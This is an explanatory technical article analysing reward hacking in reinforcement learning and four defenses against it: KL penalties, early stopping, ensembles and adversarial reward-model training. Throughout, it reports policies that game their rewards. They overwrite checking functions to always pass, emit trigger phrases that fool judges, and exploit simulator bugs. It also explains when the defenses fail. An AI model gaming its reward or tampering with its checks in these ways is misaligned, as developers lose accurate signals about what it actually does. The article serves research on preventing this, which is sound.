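# KL penalties, early stopping, reward-model ensembles and adversarial training as general defenses against reward hacking

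## What are the four defenses, and what flaws are they meant to guard against?

Reward hacking occurs when a system trained by reinforcement learning earns a high reward without doing the task its designers intended. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scorer assigns it a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The algorithm uses only the number, so any gap between the number and the intended task may reward useless work. Engineers can fix these gaps one at a time, but researchers have also proposed four defenses that do not require knowing the particular flaw: penalizing movement away from a reference model, stopping training early, combining several scorers, and retraining the scorer on attacks against it.

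### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it is a probability distribution over responses or, for a robot, actions. The proxy reward is the score used in training. The true reward is the score the designers would give if they could perfectly measure performance on the intended task.

For language models, a common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which the Chinese company DeepSeek later used for the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). GRPO samples a group of responses to one question, scores each of them, and compares each score with the rest of the group:

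Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i and Aᵢ is its "advantage". Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. In one of DeepSeek's runs, each step used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. Suppose the scorer accepts 4 of the 16 responses (reward 1) and rejects the others (reward 0). Each accepted response then has an advantage of about 1.7. If the scorer accepts only one, its advantage is about 3.9, so training reinforces a wrongly accepted response especially strongly when every honest attempt at the question failed. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of scoring errors, note that GRPO amplifies whatever the scorer accepts, including false positives (wrong responses that receive a reward).

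*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Almost no proxy qualifies, because over the set of all stochastic policies the condition holds only if one of the two rewards is constant or, as *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) interprets the result, if the proxy is a rescaled copy of the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* instead defines hacking relative to a base policy. A reasonable proxy correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behavior, and hacking has occurred when optimizing that proxy yields a policy with less true reward than the base policy.

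*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) draws a further distinction for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic correctness check typically replaces the reward model. The share of fraudulent passes can grow without reward hacking in Skalse's sense. If correct responses rise from 40% to 50% of the total while fraudulent passes rise from 5% to 20%, the fraudulent share of accepted responses climbs from 11% to 29%, even though the true reward has improved. Hacking in the strict sense requires correctness to fall while the reward rises. Many researchers call the stage of training when this happens overoptimization. In everyday usage, "reward hacking" covers both cases.

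### Three kinds of scorer

A physics simulator computes a robot's motion in small time steps, and the reward is a measurement of that motion, such as the distance covered. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes soft robots in a simulator that took coarser time steps for robots with fewer cells to save computation. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground between time steps, and the simulator pushed them back up to correct the overlap. The energy this added let the robots vibrate across the ground. Reinforcement learning also finds flaws like this. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Robust Locomotion using Demonstrations from Trajectory Optimization* (2021) describes policies for legged robots that exploited weaknesses in the simulator's contact model by generating hard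 impacts. They performed well in simulation but poorly on the real robot.

A test harness is a program that runs a submitted solution against tests and reports pass or fail. A common weakness is that the submission runs in the same environment as the checker, so it can overwrite the checking function with one that always returns "pass". In one training run that Gupta and Joshi list, the policy could overwrite its evaluator, and the rate of hacking reached 99.9% while the policy solved 1.2% of problems on the first attempt. In a much older and cruder case, GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for buggy code, "fixed" a sorting routine by making it return an empty list, which the tests did not count as out of order.

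A learned judge is any trained scorer, such as a reward model (a network trained on preference or correctness labels) or a language model prompted to grade. If the preferred answer in the training comparisons is usually the longer one, a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and the policy can then earn reward by padding. To limit this bias, *DeepSeek-R1* kept the preferred and rejected answers comparable in length across the 66,000 comparisons used to train its helpfulness reward model. The policy still hacked this reward model in one run, where the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

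In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) gather 26 anecdotes from across machine learning and argue that large pretrained models have not removed such failures and can make them worse.

### The four defenses

The KL penalty subtracts from the reward a cost for departing from a reference policy, usually the model from which training started:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

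In this formula, x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy, π_ref the reference policy and β the strength of the penalty. The logarithm's average over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A response that the policy has made a hundred times as likely as it was under the reference policy incurs a penalty of 4.6β. The idea comes from a branch of control theory. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to networks that generate melodies and molecules. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied it to language models with a learned reward, partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. Their reward model had initially learned from samples of the starting model, so its scores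 were least trustworthy on text unlike those samples. They sometimes adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near a chosen target. Later developers have mostly fixed β at a small value, such as 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*. According to Lambert in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, several 2026 recipes for tool-using agents have no KL penalty.

Early stopping leaves the reward unchanged and limits how long the policy trains on it. Training stops after a chosen number of steps, or once the KL divergence from the reference policy, a rough measure of how much the policy has been optimized, reaches a chosen value. The practice comes from supervised learning, where engineers stop training when the error on held-out data begins to rise. In reinforcement learning, developers can track a trusted measure of the true reward and stop when it starts to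 fall. Without such a measure, they have to choose the stopping point in advance from experience. DeepSeek took a similar approach in the last reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, which ran for 1,700 steps. The developers added the preference-based rewards only for the final 400 steps because they had found that longer training on those rewards may lead to hacking.

An ensemble scores each response with several scorers and treats disagreement as a warning. One common form is

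R = mean(r₁, …, rₖ) − λ · variance(r₁, …, rₖ)

where the second term is an uncertainty penalty and λ sets its weight. Suppose that three reward models give one response 0.7 each and another response 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Both averages are 0.7, but with λ = 2 the first response keeps its 0.7 and the second drops to 0.54. A stricter rule takes the minimum, which would leave the second response with 0.3. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, suggested combining several rewards by averaging, by taking the minimum or by taking quantiles. The members could be different implementations of one function or different proxies for one goal. The agenda also named the main weakness, which is that some bad behaviors may affect all the rewards in a correlated manner.

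Adversarial reward-model training tries to fix the reward model's flaws directly. Developers search for responses that the reward model rates highly but that people, or a more trustworthy scorer, rate as bad. They add these responses to the training data with the correct labels, retrain the reward model, and search again. The method comes from work on image classifiers, which can be fooled by small, deliberate changes to a picture. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed a reward function that would itself search for situations that the trained system rates as high-reward and a human rates as low-reward. A milder variant uses the policy's ordinary outputs in place of a deliberate search. Ziegler and colleagues collected fresh human labels on these outputs and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. On one summarization dataset, labelers preferred the resulting policy to one trained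 without fresh labels 71% of the time. On simpler tasks of writing in a given style, the two policies did about equally well.

### Noisy judges and repeatable bugs

Except in the melody and molecule work, which used hand-written rewards, these defenses were developed mainly for learned judges. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still introduces the KL penalty as a response to reward-model errors. These errors are often thought of as noise. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, points out that about 20% of the labels in a carefully annotated dataset are wrong, and calls for algorithms that are robust to "noisy reward signals". A bug in code looks like a different sort of problem, because an overwritten checking function returns the same false pass every time and resampling won't average it away. For a memory bug in the reward code, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested careful engineering: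 formal verification, testing, and isolation of the agent from its reward signal.

Developers tend to regard programmatic scorers as safer than learned reward models. DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack neural reward models, and Lambert writes that the KL penalty now plays a smaller role because verifiable rewards carry a lower risk of overoptimization. Exploits may well be rarer with programmatic scorers, but we can infer little from that about what happens once a policy finds one. The KL penalty is also weakest or absent in the runs where exploiting a bug would most reliably produce reward.

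The distinction between a noisy judge and a repeatable bug is also blurry, because a noisy judge's errors can be repeatable too. Noise enters a reward model through its training labels. Once training ends, the model is deterministic, so the same response to the same prompt gets the same mistaken score each time. (A language model that samples its verdict adds some randomness, but its bias toward certain responses remains.) Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approve a response containing only a colon, and a training run in which 94.26% of outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:" because the judge accepted it.

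Repeatable errors also don't always increase the policy's reward. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) documents a simulated can whose speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 meters per second in one physics step, while the robot wasn't touching it. The robot had placed the can correctly, but the glitch turned the success into a failure. So asking about three properties of the error seems more useful than asking whether the scorer is a program or a network.

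Reward errors differ in whether the policy can learn to trigger them. The probability of a random error depends only on whether the response is right or wrong, so the policy cannot learn to cause one. A systematic error is tied to some property of the response, such as its length or opening phrase. It becomes an exploitable false positive when it rewards wrong responses and the policy produces the property often enough for training to reinforce it. If the KL penalty and early stopping help here, they do so by limiting how far the policy moves toward a trigger that the reference policy rarely produces.

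Whether an ensemble helps depends on whether its scorers share the same error. A second simulator that handles contact differently may not let the same robot sink into the floor, but three copies of one harness will produce the same false pass three times. Learned judges may also share many of their errors. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. An ensemble can therefore be a better defense against a code bug than against a flaw in a learned judge.

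Designers can sometimes patch an error once they have found it. The builders of the soft-robot simulator increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and adjusted the time step, and got more realistic movement. In *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026), a driving policy had learned to flick the steering between its limits, which had no drawback in the simulator. A penalty on that oscillation eliminated the weaving on the physical car without hurting its cornering. Patching does not always succeed. An evolutionary search for low-energy arrangements of carbon put all the atoms at one point in space. The physicists corrected their model, but the next solutions broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

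Because a learned judge has no faulty line of code to correct, its developers can only add examples, retrain, and hope that the correction generalizes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that a better reward model can in principle solve reward gaming, where the reward function wrongly scores some behavior highly, but considers success in practice one of the largest open questions about the approach. It treats reward tampering, where the agent bypasses or changes the scorer, as a separate problem. A submission that overwrites its own checker is an example of tampering. The fix is to move the checker out of the submission's reach, since the submission could overwrite more accurate tests too.

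## Does it matter whether a scoring error is random or repeatable?

Scoring errors that are strictly random average out algebraically, so the policy still learns the intended task, only from a weaker signal. Repeatable errors come with no such guarantee, and in the worst experiments they leave the policy performing far worse than when it started. Many repeatable errors do little harm, however, and the destructive ones are those the policy can learn to trigger.

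### Why random errors mostly slow training

Let r* be the true reward of a response (1 if it is correct, 0 if it is wrong) and r̃ the reward that the checker returns. The false-positive rate ρ⁺ is the probability that the checker accepts a wrong response, and the false-negative rate ρ⁻ is the probability that it rejects a correct one. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if, given r*, it does not depend on the question x or the response y:

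P(r̃ | x, y, r*) = P(r̃ | r*)

Any other error is systematic. The rates ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ stay constant throughout training when errors are random, but they can change when errors are systematic, because the policy changes what it writes.

Under random errors, a wrong response earns ρ⁺ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ⁻. A single formula covers both cases:

E[r̃ | r*] = ρ⁺ + J·r*, where J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

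J, known as Youden's index, is the rate at which the checker accepts correct responses minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. It equals 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that does no better than chance, and it is negative for a checker that prefers wrong responses. The group mean that GRPO subtracts contains the same constant ρ⁺, so the constant cancels:

E[r̃ᵢ − mean(r̃)] = J·(r*ᵢ − mean(r*))

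Suppose that 4 of 16 responses are correct and that the checker accepts 20% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of correct ones, so J = 0.7. A correct response then gets an average reward of 0.9, a wrong one gets 0.2, and the group mean is 0.375. The correct response is 0.525 above the mean and the wrong one 0.175 below it. With a perfect checker these distances would be 0.75 and 0.25, so the errors multiply both by J. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors raise from 0.43 to 0.48. The gap in advantage between a correct and a wrong response shrinks from 2.3 to about 1.4 but stays positive.

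Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this gap, which equals J/σ with σ the standard deviation, into a model of training. In its simplest form, with one correct and one wrong type of response, the probability p of a wrong response changes as

dp/dt = −η·(J/σ)·p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Only J can change the sign of the right-hand side. If J is positive, wrong responses die out; if J is zero, nothing systematic happens; if J is negative, wrong responses take over. Noise that leaves J above zero affects the speed of learning but not its end point, which Rad and colleagues summarize as "rate, not fate". At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps.

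Because random errors distort the reward in a simple way, developers can also correct for them. If they know both error rates, they can use (r̃ − ρ⁺)/J as the reward, since its expected value is r*. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds corrections of this kind into GRPO-style training. The correction has to come after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel it. It also amplifies noise when J is small.

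### How much random noise a policy tolerates

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems with no KL penalty. They flipped the test harness's verdicts at chosen rates and ran each setting five times. The untrained model solved about 13% of the validation problems on the first attempt. After 1,410 steps with correct verdicts, it solved 20.8%. With J = 0.7 it reached 18.6%, with J = 0 it hardly changed (13.4%), and with J = −0.1 it fell to 0.16%. The runs were too short to show whether the models trained with noisy verdicts would eventually have matched the one trained with correct verdicts.

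The type of error mattered as well as J. At J = 0.3, a policy trained with only false negatives reached 16.0%, and one trained with only false positives reached 14.6%. This may be because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which rises sharply when a checker accepts 70% of wrong responses from a policy that solves only 13% of problems. At the start of training, the J/σ formula gives an advantage gap of about 0.7 with false positives and 1.6 with false negatives. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports the same ordering for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose average score across six benchmarks fell from 48.4 to 47.8 with 10% false negatives and to 46.8 with 10% false positives.

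Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance in a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on basic Python problems. In their main experiment, they inverted the test results of all 16 responses to a question at once, with probability p. This reverses every advantage in the group, so the average advantage is 1 − 2p times its clean value, as the J formula predicts for equal error rates. Average validation reward stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean run's 0.890 at every noise rate they tried up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. At 40% it dropped substantially. The confidence intervals are wide, though, and at 20% noise they include a loss of almost 3 points.

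J alone does not determine the result, even for random noise. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of individual responses instead of 10% of whole groups, the best validation reward was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for group flips and 0.900 without noise. All three settings had few runs, but the difference has a plausible mechanism. Flipping one response changes its rank within the group, and the normalization then changes the other responses' advantages too. The model also matters. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics benchmark despite wrong rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without noise, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were wrong.

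"Rate, not fate" also assumes that training can continue as long as needed and that nothing else constrains the policy. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) concludes instead that random flips make the final policy worse. Gupta and Joshi attribute the disagreement to the training setup in that paper's experiments, which used a fixed budget and a KL penalty. Rad and colleagues' own model predicts that some wrong responses remain when there is a KL penalty.

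All of these experiments drew new random errors each time, so a policy could not learn to cause them. Plesner and colleagues say that their noise does not represent a checker's persistent blind spots. When they replaced the test harness with language models that predicted whether each test would pass, the best validation reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The smaller judge's scores kept rising as true performance declined.

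### What happens when the policy can trigger the error

J can start well above zero and shrink during training. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the checker initially accepted 69.5% of responses, and 30.5% of responses were correct. It accepted nearly all the correct ones and about 56% of the wrong ones, so J was roughly 0.44. If the errors had been random, the policy should have improved, but after GRPO training on only 320 responses, acceptance had risen to 99.4% and correctness had fallen to 2.2%. By then the checker accepted almost every wrong response, and J was close to zero. All five runs showed the same pattern.

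Egashira and colleagues studied this process in a more controlled setting. They used arithmetic with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can compute the true reward exactly. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with a variant of GRPO for up to 500 steps, sampling four responses to each of 64 new questions per step. They inserted one error at a time into an otherwise correct checker. The table gives the share of test questions that each model answered correctly on a single attempt (pass@1). Every row after the first is a separate training run.

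| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Always correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

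Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. A policy can learn to avoid false negatives, sometimes in unexpected ways. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

The false positives had more lasting effects. When the checker tolerated near misses, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Once all four responses to a question receive the same reward, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them, so its accuracy leveled off. Accuracy leveled off similarly in the "Certainly" case, where the policy began its responses with "Certainly!" and then mostly reasoned correctly.

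The "python" trigger was far more destructive because the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented program output, rather than just inserting the word into a normal solution. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one such response gave −33.054. The checker rewarded such responses regardless of the answer, and the policy lost the arithmetic ability it had started with. The pattern recurred with three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

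A checker's initial error rate does not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted by allowing only those on one side of the correct value. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the final result worse, probably because the policy learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

### Starting frequency and conditional advantage

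To explain why one trigger causes a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues measured how the triggered behavior relates to correctness. They defined the conditional advantage of a trigger t as

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) · Σ A*(yᵢ), summed over the responses yᵢ in S_t

where S_t is the set of responses containing the trigger and A* is the advantage that a perfect checker would assign. C(t) is positive if responses with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group, and negative if they tend to be worse.

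They then sampled 10,240 responses from the untrained OLMo model, picked out three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them, and used about 60 of these phrases as triggers, with one training run for each. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
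| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

A phrase with a positive conditional advantage spreads even if it is rare at first, because training on correct answers reinforces it too. The policy then earns its reward by using the phrase and stops improving, but it keeps most of its skill. For a phrase with a negative conditional advantage, starting frequency determines whether it spreads. "Reason step by" was common enough for the false reward to reinforce it, and the policy ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and it faded. One likely reason is that a rare phrase seldom appears in a group of four responses. If its appearances were independent, 78% of groups would contain no response with "let me verify",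 and in those groups only correct answers would earn a reward.

How reliably the trigger works also matters. When "python" earned the false reward only 80% of the time, neither model fully collapsed, and Qwen began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policies no longer exploited the trigger, and training went almost as well as with a correct checker. This is probably because a trigger that works half the time earns an average reward of 0.5, while a policy that has learned the arithmetic earns about 0.9. A trigger that works every time earns 1.0, so the policy has no incentive to return to the task.

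### Alternating with a correct checker

Developers with a perfect but expensive checker could use it on only some training steps. Egashira and colleagues found that when they used one on every tenth step, most of the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. For the "python" trigger, this only slightly slowed the collapse, and preventing it took the perfect checker on every second step.

Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger. It learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, so the faulty checker accepted everything and the policy learned more only from steps that used the correct checker. The method therefore protects the policy's accuracy but does not remove the exploit, which could still matter if the triggered behavior is itself undesirable.

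### Code and learned judges fall on both sides

The 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi survey fit the same overall pattern. Random errors mostly slow learning, exploitable false positives lead to plateaus or collapse, and systematic errors that the policy cannot trigger either erode accuracy gradually or do little damage. Wrong answer keys, for example, erode accuracy gradually. When researchers replaced 10% of the correct reference answers with a model's own wrong ones, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points. Replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8 points.

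There is much less evidence on defenses. Only seven of the studies tested a defense against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. None of them tested the corrections for random noise. The survey also found no theory of exploitable errors comparable to the J analysis. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the pattern may not hold as well for other model families.

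It is more useful to distinguish errors that a policy can learn to trigger from errors that it cannot. This differs from the distinction between code and learned judges, because some program errors are clearly exploitable, such as a test harness that a submission can overwrite. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic checker that tested only whether the predicted labels were right. Policies listed the labels instead of working out the rule behind them, and the reward diverged from true performance after about 250 steps.

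Other scoring errors are just as repeatable but much less harmful. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 Python problems, using either the original tests, about three per problem, or a stricter set of roughly a hundred per problem. The original tests accepted the same wrong programs every time, which inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But the share of false positives among accepted programs did not grow over 400 steps, and the two versions of the model finished 0.2 points apart on new problems. The false positives were ordinary mistakes that the model already made before this training, and they shared no trick that training could reinforce. In the largest group of them, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were distinct. Larger models or longer training might still lead to exploitation of the tests.

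Some learned judges accept almost anything that contains a fixed phrase. To see which biases a policy would learn to exploit, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to a language-model judge's score for one superficial feature at a time, such as certain words or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks with four biases each. The policy exploited six of the eight combinations, starting between steps 68 and 478. It never exploited the bonus for blessing phrases in the instruction-following task or for a particular format in the medical task, perhaps because it rarely produced those features by chance.

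Hacking started earlier when the rewarded feature tended to occur in successful responses, which resembles the effect of a positive conditional advantage. In the instruction-following task, the model started exploiting the bonus for certain words at step 116, and those words were slightly more common in successful responses. It started exploiting the bonus for self-praise, which was less common in successful responses, at step 478.

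An error that ruins one policy can be harmless to another. Egashira and colleagues repeated their "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. The model never wrote the word, and it learned arithmetic as if the checker had no flaw.

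## What does a KL penalty do to an exploit, mathematically?

A KL penalty reduces the policy's reward for making a response more likely than it was under the reference policy, whether that response is an honest solution or an exploit. If an exploit and an honest solution get the same reward, the best policy under the penalty produces them in the same ratio as the reference policy did. This gives good protection on tasks where the reference policy already produces honest solutions far more often than the exploit. Where honest solutions are rarer than the exploit, no penalty strength will make them more common than it.

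### The best policy under the penalty

Fix one prompt and let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes response y. Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the reference policy, in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. To find the maximum, multiply each reference probability by exp(r/β) and divide by the total, Z, so that the results sum to 1:

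π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β·ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β·ln Z. Substituting this for r(y) in J leaves

J(π) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique best policy.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that the same formula appears in statistical physics as the Boltzmann distribution, with β as the temperature. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret it as Bayes' rule, where the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Under this interpretation, a false pass is false evidence, and the policy updates on it exactly as it would on a true pass.

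### Equal rewards keep their reference odds

Dividing the formula for response a by the formula for response b removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)]·exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

When a and b earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and β drops out. The best policy therefore keeps the reference policy's ratio of honest solutions to exploits, whether that is 200 to 1 or 1 to 100. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe training at this optimum as a filter that increases the share of accepted responses to a prompt without changing the mix among them.

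*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2026) reaches the same conclusion about diversity. Lowering β does not raise the probability of a rare correct solution relative to a common one. The paper proposes raising the reward for good responses that the reference policy seldom produces. This could make a rare honest solution more likely, but because the reward determines which responses count as good, it would presumably do the same for a rare exploit.

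Without a KL penalty, the objective does not depend on the reference policy's odds of an honest pass versus a hacked one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* points out that moving probability between honest and hacked passes leaves the average reward unchanged as long as the total acceptance rate stays the same. A policy that always writes one exploit therefore scores as well as one that always solves the task. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that an arbitrarily small penalty breaks this tie. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference policy conditioned on passing. Of all the policies that always pass, this one is closest to the reference policy.

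### How strong the penalty has to be

Suppose that only one kind of response to a prompt earns anything. It has reference probability p and reward r, and everything else earns 0. Its share under the best policy is

p·exp(r/β) / (1 − p + p·exp(r/β))

This probability exceeds one half when β is below r / ln((1 − p)/p), which for small p is almost exactly r / ln(1/p). Because the threshold depends on the logarithm of p, an exploit's rarity gives little protection. With a reward of 1, a response with reference probability 0.02 becomes dominant below β ≈ 0.26, one with probability 0.0001 below about 0.11, and one with probability 0.000001 below about 0.07. The last response is a hundred times rarer than the second, but its threshold is only about a third lower.

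Developers have mostly used values of β far below these thresholds. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, at which the formula allows a response with a starting probability of one in 70 billion to dominate the model's output. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001, at which the penalty excludes practically nothing.

The threshold is calculated as if every response other than the exploit fails. If honest solutions also pass, they take some of the probability the exploit would otherwise get. The table shows how the best policy divides its probability when any passing response earns a reward of 1 and the exploit has a probability of 0.0001 under the reference policy.

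| Reference probability of an honest solution | β | Honest | Exploit | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 75% | 0.4% | 25% |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.000001 | 0.2 | 0.015% | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.7% | 68% | 31% |
| 0.000001 | 0.05 | 1% | 99% | 0.002% |

In the first two rows, honest solutions start out 200 times as common as the exploit and stay that way. At β = 0.1 the penalty alone is too weak to keep the exploit rare, but honest solutions take up the probability that the exploit would otherwise gain.

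In the other rows, the exploit starts out 100 times as common as an honest solution. A penalty of β = 0.2 keeps the exploit rare, but 98.5% of responses still fail, so the policy has learned almost nothing. Weakening the penalty makes both more common, but there are still 100 exploits for every honest solution, so the honest share can never exceed 1 in 101. No value of β can make a rare honest solution common while keeping a more common exploit rare if both earn the same reward.

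Real training sets mix easy and hard prompts, which makes the pooled share of exploits among passes misleading. Suppose the probability of an honest pass is 0.5 on an easy prompt and 0.000001 on a hard one, and the probability of the exploit is 0.0001 on both. Exploits make up 0.04% of all passes under the reference policy and about 40% under the best policy at β = 0.1. The odds of an exploit versus an honest pass stay the same on each prompt, but the pooled share rises because the hard prompt produces almost no passes before training and many afterward. Li and colleagues average the fraudulent share prompt by prompt because, in their setup, the pooled share rises by 0.057 under pure filtering.

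Small differences in reward can reverse the reference odds. Suppose a flaky test harness randomly fails 10% of honest solutions but never fails the exploit, so their average rewards are 0.9 and 1.0. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the exploit's odds by only 2.7. At β = 0.01, it multiplies them by 22,000, which would change odds of 1 to 200 into 110 to 1. If the exploit instead works only half the time, its average reward is 0.5, and at β = 0.1 its odds against a fully reliable honest solution shrink by a factor of about 150. A weaker penalty would shrink them further, because it suppresses exploits more when their average reward is lower than that of honest work.

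### Scores without a ceiling

Under a pass/fail reward, an exploit can score no higher than a perfect solution. Simulator scores such as distance or speed often have no such cap. If an exploit outscores a legitimate solution by Δ, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β multiplies the exploit's odds relative to that solution by exp(Δ/β), so β must grow in proportion to Δ to keep this multiplier fixed.

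Suppose a simulated robot earns 1 point per meter, an honest gait covers 10 meters, and a physics bug carries the robot 30 meters. Suppose also that the reference policy triggers the bug once for every 100 million honest runs. At β = 1, the odds of the exploit relative to the honest gait rise by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the exploit ends up almost five times as common as the honest gait. Keeping the exploit to at most 1% of the honest gait's frequency requires β of at least 1.45. At β = 1.45, the robot can still learn to walk, because the odds of the honest gait relative to standing still rise by a factor of about 1,000.

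Now let the bug carry the robot 300 meters. Containing it takes a β of about 21, and at that strength the honest gait gains only a factor of 1.6 over standing still. A penalty that stops this exploit stops nearly all learning. Designers also have to choose β before they know how much the bug pays. (Measuring the divergence in actions adds a further difficulty, because a small change in a robot's actions can lead it into very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues penalize changes in the states visited instead.)

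### Heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyzed the case where scoring errors have no upper limit. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly the probability of very large errors falls under the reference policy. X is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) eventually falls more slowly than every exponential, which means that e^(tx)·P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. Otherwise X is light-tailed.

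If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. The construction is simple. Take a very high score t and raise the probability of exceeding it to 1/t, leaving the policy otherwise almost unchanged. This adds at least about 1 to the average reward, at a cost of roughly

(1/t)·ln[(1/t) / P(U > t)]

Suppose that P(U > t) = 1/t³. The KL divergence is then about 0.014 nats for t = 1,000 and about 0.00003 nats for t = 1,000,000. With a light tail such as P(U > t) = e^(−t), it instead approaches 1 nat as t grows, so extra reward always requires some divergence. Likewise, if the true reward V is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence can hardly improve it. A heavy-tailed error therefore permits policies with an enormous proxy reward, almost no penalty and no more true reward than the reference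 policy. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

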